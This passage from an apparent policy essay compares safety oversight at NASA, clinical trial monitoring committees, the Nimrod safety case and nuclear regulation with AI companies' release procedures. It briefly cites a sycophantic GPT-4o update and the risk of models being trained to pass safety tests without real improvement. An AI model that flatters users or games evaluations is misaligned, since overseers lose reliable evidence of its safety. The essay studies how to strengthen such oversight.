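Griffin was also responsible for finishing the space station before the shuttles retired, and he gave the schedule as one reason to fly. NASA's procedure made sure he heard the objections, but it could not remove this conflict of interest.

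A review can also end in a delay. In February 2009, NASA's managers spent a day discussing a fuel valve that had broken on an earlier flight and decided they did not know enough to launch Discovery. They ordered more tests, and the shuttle flew in March.

An AI company could copy the procedure without a new law. Scolese and O'Connor's reasoning suggests it would also be useful to ask dissenters what precaution would make the decision acceptable to them. Someone who opposes a general release might accept one limited to 200 customers, and executives should know that before they decide whether to release the model.

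### Committees that see a trial's results before its sponsor

In a large clinical trial, some patients receive a new drug and others a placebo or standard treatment. Patients, doctors and the company paying for the trial (the sponsor) usually do not know who received what. A data monitoring committee, typically made up of doctors and at least one statistician from outside the company, has this information. It sees the results for each group while the trial is running and recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop it.

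The sponsor appoints and pays the committee, and makes the final decision. Before any results arrive, the two agree on a charter that sets out how often the committee meets, who may attend the closed part of the meeting, and what would lead it to recommend stopping the trial. A separate statistician normally prepares the confidential results so that the sponsor's staff do not learn them by accident. This secrecy protects the trial, because a sponsor that knew its drug was doing badly might change how it measured success.

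In 2006, Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, in about 15,000 people. On 30 November, its chief executive praised the drug to investors. Two days later, Pfizer learned from the trial's monitoring committee that 82 patients taking torcetrapib with an older drug had died, compared with 51 taking the older drug alone. Pfizer stopped the trial that day and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent around $800 million.

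Those deaths can illustrate a simple stopping rule. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and the charter tells the committee to recommend stopping if the new drug's group has more deaths and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, less than 1% of the time. If the drug makes no difference, each death is equally likely to be in either group, so the committee would expect about 66 or 67 of the 133 deaths in each. If the new drug's group had 81 deaths and the other had 52, the trial would continue, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 1.5% of the time. If the split were 82 to 51, that probability would fall to about 0.9%, and the committee would recommend stopping.

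| Total deaths | Smallest number in the drug's group that triggers the rule | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 29 | 73% |
| 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 133 | 82 | 62% |
| 200 | 119 | 60% |

When there are few deaths, the committee needs a very uneven split, because chance alone can easily produce a moderate one. As the number grows, a smaller imbalance is enough.

Committees also have to account for checking the data more than once. If a committee accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of five evenly spaced meetings, its chance of at least one would be about 14%. Charters therefore often require much stronger evidence to stop a trial at early meetings, especially when the reason is that the drug seems to work. Many require less evidence to stop for harm, since more patients could be hurt while the committee waits.

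Repeated testing can mislead AI companies into thinking an unsafe model is safe. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test. If staff test it five times, making small changes between tests that do not improve it, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. A safety report that includes only the last result would hide the earlier failures. The company should decide in advance how many attempts it will allow, and report all of them.

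Keeping some test results from the developer could help too. Staff who see every score can train the model until the scores improve, even if its behaviour elsewhere does not. An outside committee could run secret tests and tell the company only whether the model met the agreed standard. If the model failed, the committee would have to reveal enough for staff to fix the problem, and then use new tests.

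The method would work less well after a release, because there is usually no comparison group, although OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had one. A committee could use such a comparison to look for common harms, such as conversations that encourage delusions. It could not use one for catastrophic cyberattacks, because it would have to wait for several to happen before it could compare the groups.

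A rule chosen in advance can also be wrong. Biogen stopped its Alzheimer's trials after an interim analysis predicted failure, but later data from one of them looked better. This is why sponsors can overrule their committees. The US FDA expects sponsors to report their committees' safety recommendations, so if a company continued a trial despite a warning, the regulator would know about the warning too.

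### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The part of the aircraft where the fire began had no fire suppression system.

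The Nimrod's safety case was supposed to find such dangers. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, prepared most of it, and a team at the Ministry of Defence finished it in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

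In the review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the danger from the hot pipe was in both groups. He found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry had put a relatively junior person in charge, and its team did not read BAE's reports carefully and later classed the fire risk as "Tolerable".

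QinetiQ could have caught this. It never clarified what its role required, sent an inadequately briefed representative to the crucial meeting, and asked no intelligent questions. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. A manager who saw QinetiQ's name would reasonably have assumed that a second group of engineers had checked the analysis. QinetiQ's involvement therefore made the safety case more dangerous, because it gave people a reason not to check it themselves.

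People involved also assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was evidence, but it was weaker than it looked because British Aerospace had fitted the permanent in-flight refuelling system only in about 1989, the aircraft were ageing, and the air force had begun using them more heavily. In November 2004, a hot-air duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a wake-up call. An AI company that points to months of use without a serious incident should ask whether the model, its tools or its customers have changed.

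BAE Systems responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", while QinetiQ promised to learn from the report, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE's point is fair about the source of the fuel, since most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it, but it does not explain why so many hazards were still open when the company handed over its work.

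Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, called the result "paper safety". None of the people who flew or maintained Nimrods at their home base had helped with the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials accepted it during a PowerPoint session. He also criticised auditors of military safety cases for checking whether people had followed the process instead of whether the argument was right. The annual audits in Illinois could have the same weakness.

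Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write shorter safety cases themselves, with a major role for crews and maintenance staff, and to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would assume safety from the start. In *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new independent airworthiness authority. However, Feakins and colleagues noted that the ministry rejected risk cases.

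An organization can write its safety case in-house and still ask for outside reviews, because writing the case and challenging it are different jobs. People who know the system should write the case, and people with no stake in its conclusion should look for mistakes. At an AI company, the writers should include the people who run the monitoring system and answer its alerts at night, because they know which alerts staff ignore.

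ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for nuclear inspectors, reprints Haddon-Cave's criticisms. ONR also expects operators to disclose where they have used AI to draft or analyse a safety case, and to check the result properly. AI developers should follow the same rule when a model helps write its own safety report.

A contract with an outside reviewer can prevent a repeat of QinetiQ's failure fairly cheaply if it names the documents the reviewer must read and the calculations they must repeat, and requires them to sign a statement of which of these they completed. METR's reviews of Anthropic came close to this.

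### How AI companies' procedures compare

Operators in most of these systems appoint the specialists who challenge them, so AI companies are not unusual in doing the same. They differ more in what happens when the operator disagrees with those specialists. A British nuclear operator must notify its regulator of the disagreement, and a dispute at NASA can go up to the administrator. OpenAI's framework does not require its chief executive to disclose a disagreement with the safety advisory group.

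One objection is that the nuclear rule works only because ONR can use its legal powers after receiving the notice. An AI company's board committee would be a weaker recipient, particularly if its members also sit on the company's board. But OpenAI's committee can already halt a release, and mainly lacks a reliable way to learn when it should consider doing so. Requiring the chief executive to send it written reasons before acting against the advisory group's advice would address that.

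This duty should add little paperwork of the kind that failed on the Nimrod, because it would apply only when executives reject advice, and a page of reasons would usually be enough. The greater danger is that advisers would soften their recommendations to avoid a formal dispute. The committee could notice this more easily if it received the minutes of every meeting, as ONR does from nuclear operators.

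| System | Who appoints the challenger? | What can the challenger see? | Must the operator answer advice? | Can the challenger go over the operator's head? | What criteria exist in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear site | Operator, but ONR can reject a committee member | Safety cases and other papers the operator refers to it | Yes, with reasons to ONR if it rejects advice | ONR receives the minutes, and the chair has a route to the board or senior managers. | Safety limits and operating conditions in the safety case |
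| British offshore platform | Operator | Critical equipment and its records | It must record the verifier's reservations. | No special route, but the regulator can inspect the records. | A performance standard for each critical item |
| NASA flight | NASA's leaders, outside the programme | The programme's technical data | Yes, formal dissent requires a decision at a higher level. | Yes, up to the administrator | Technical requirements, with exemptions only by approval |
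| Clinical trial | Sponsor | Results for each group, which the sponsor does not see | The sponsor decides, and the FDA expects to hear of safety recommendations. | Usually only through the sponsor | A charter, often with numerical stopping rules |
| OpenAI | Chief executive for the advisory group; company for outside assessors | Both internal reports for the group; access by contract for outsiders | It documents the group's reasoning but does not promise to disclose disagreements. | The board can reverse a decision if it learns of the dispute. | Capability thresholds, but no numerical standard for sufficient safeguards |
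| Anthropic | Company, though its Trust can approve reviewers of Risk Reports | For METR's embedded team, roughly what the company's risk staff see | It has responded to some of METR's advice. | METR can publish its findings, with narrow redactions. | Capability thresholds, with much left to judgement |
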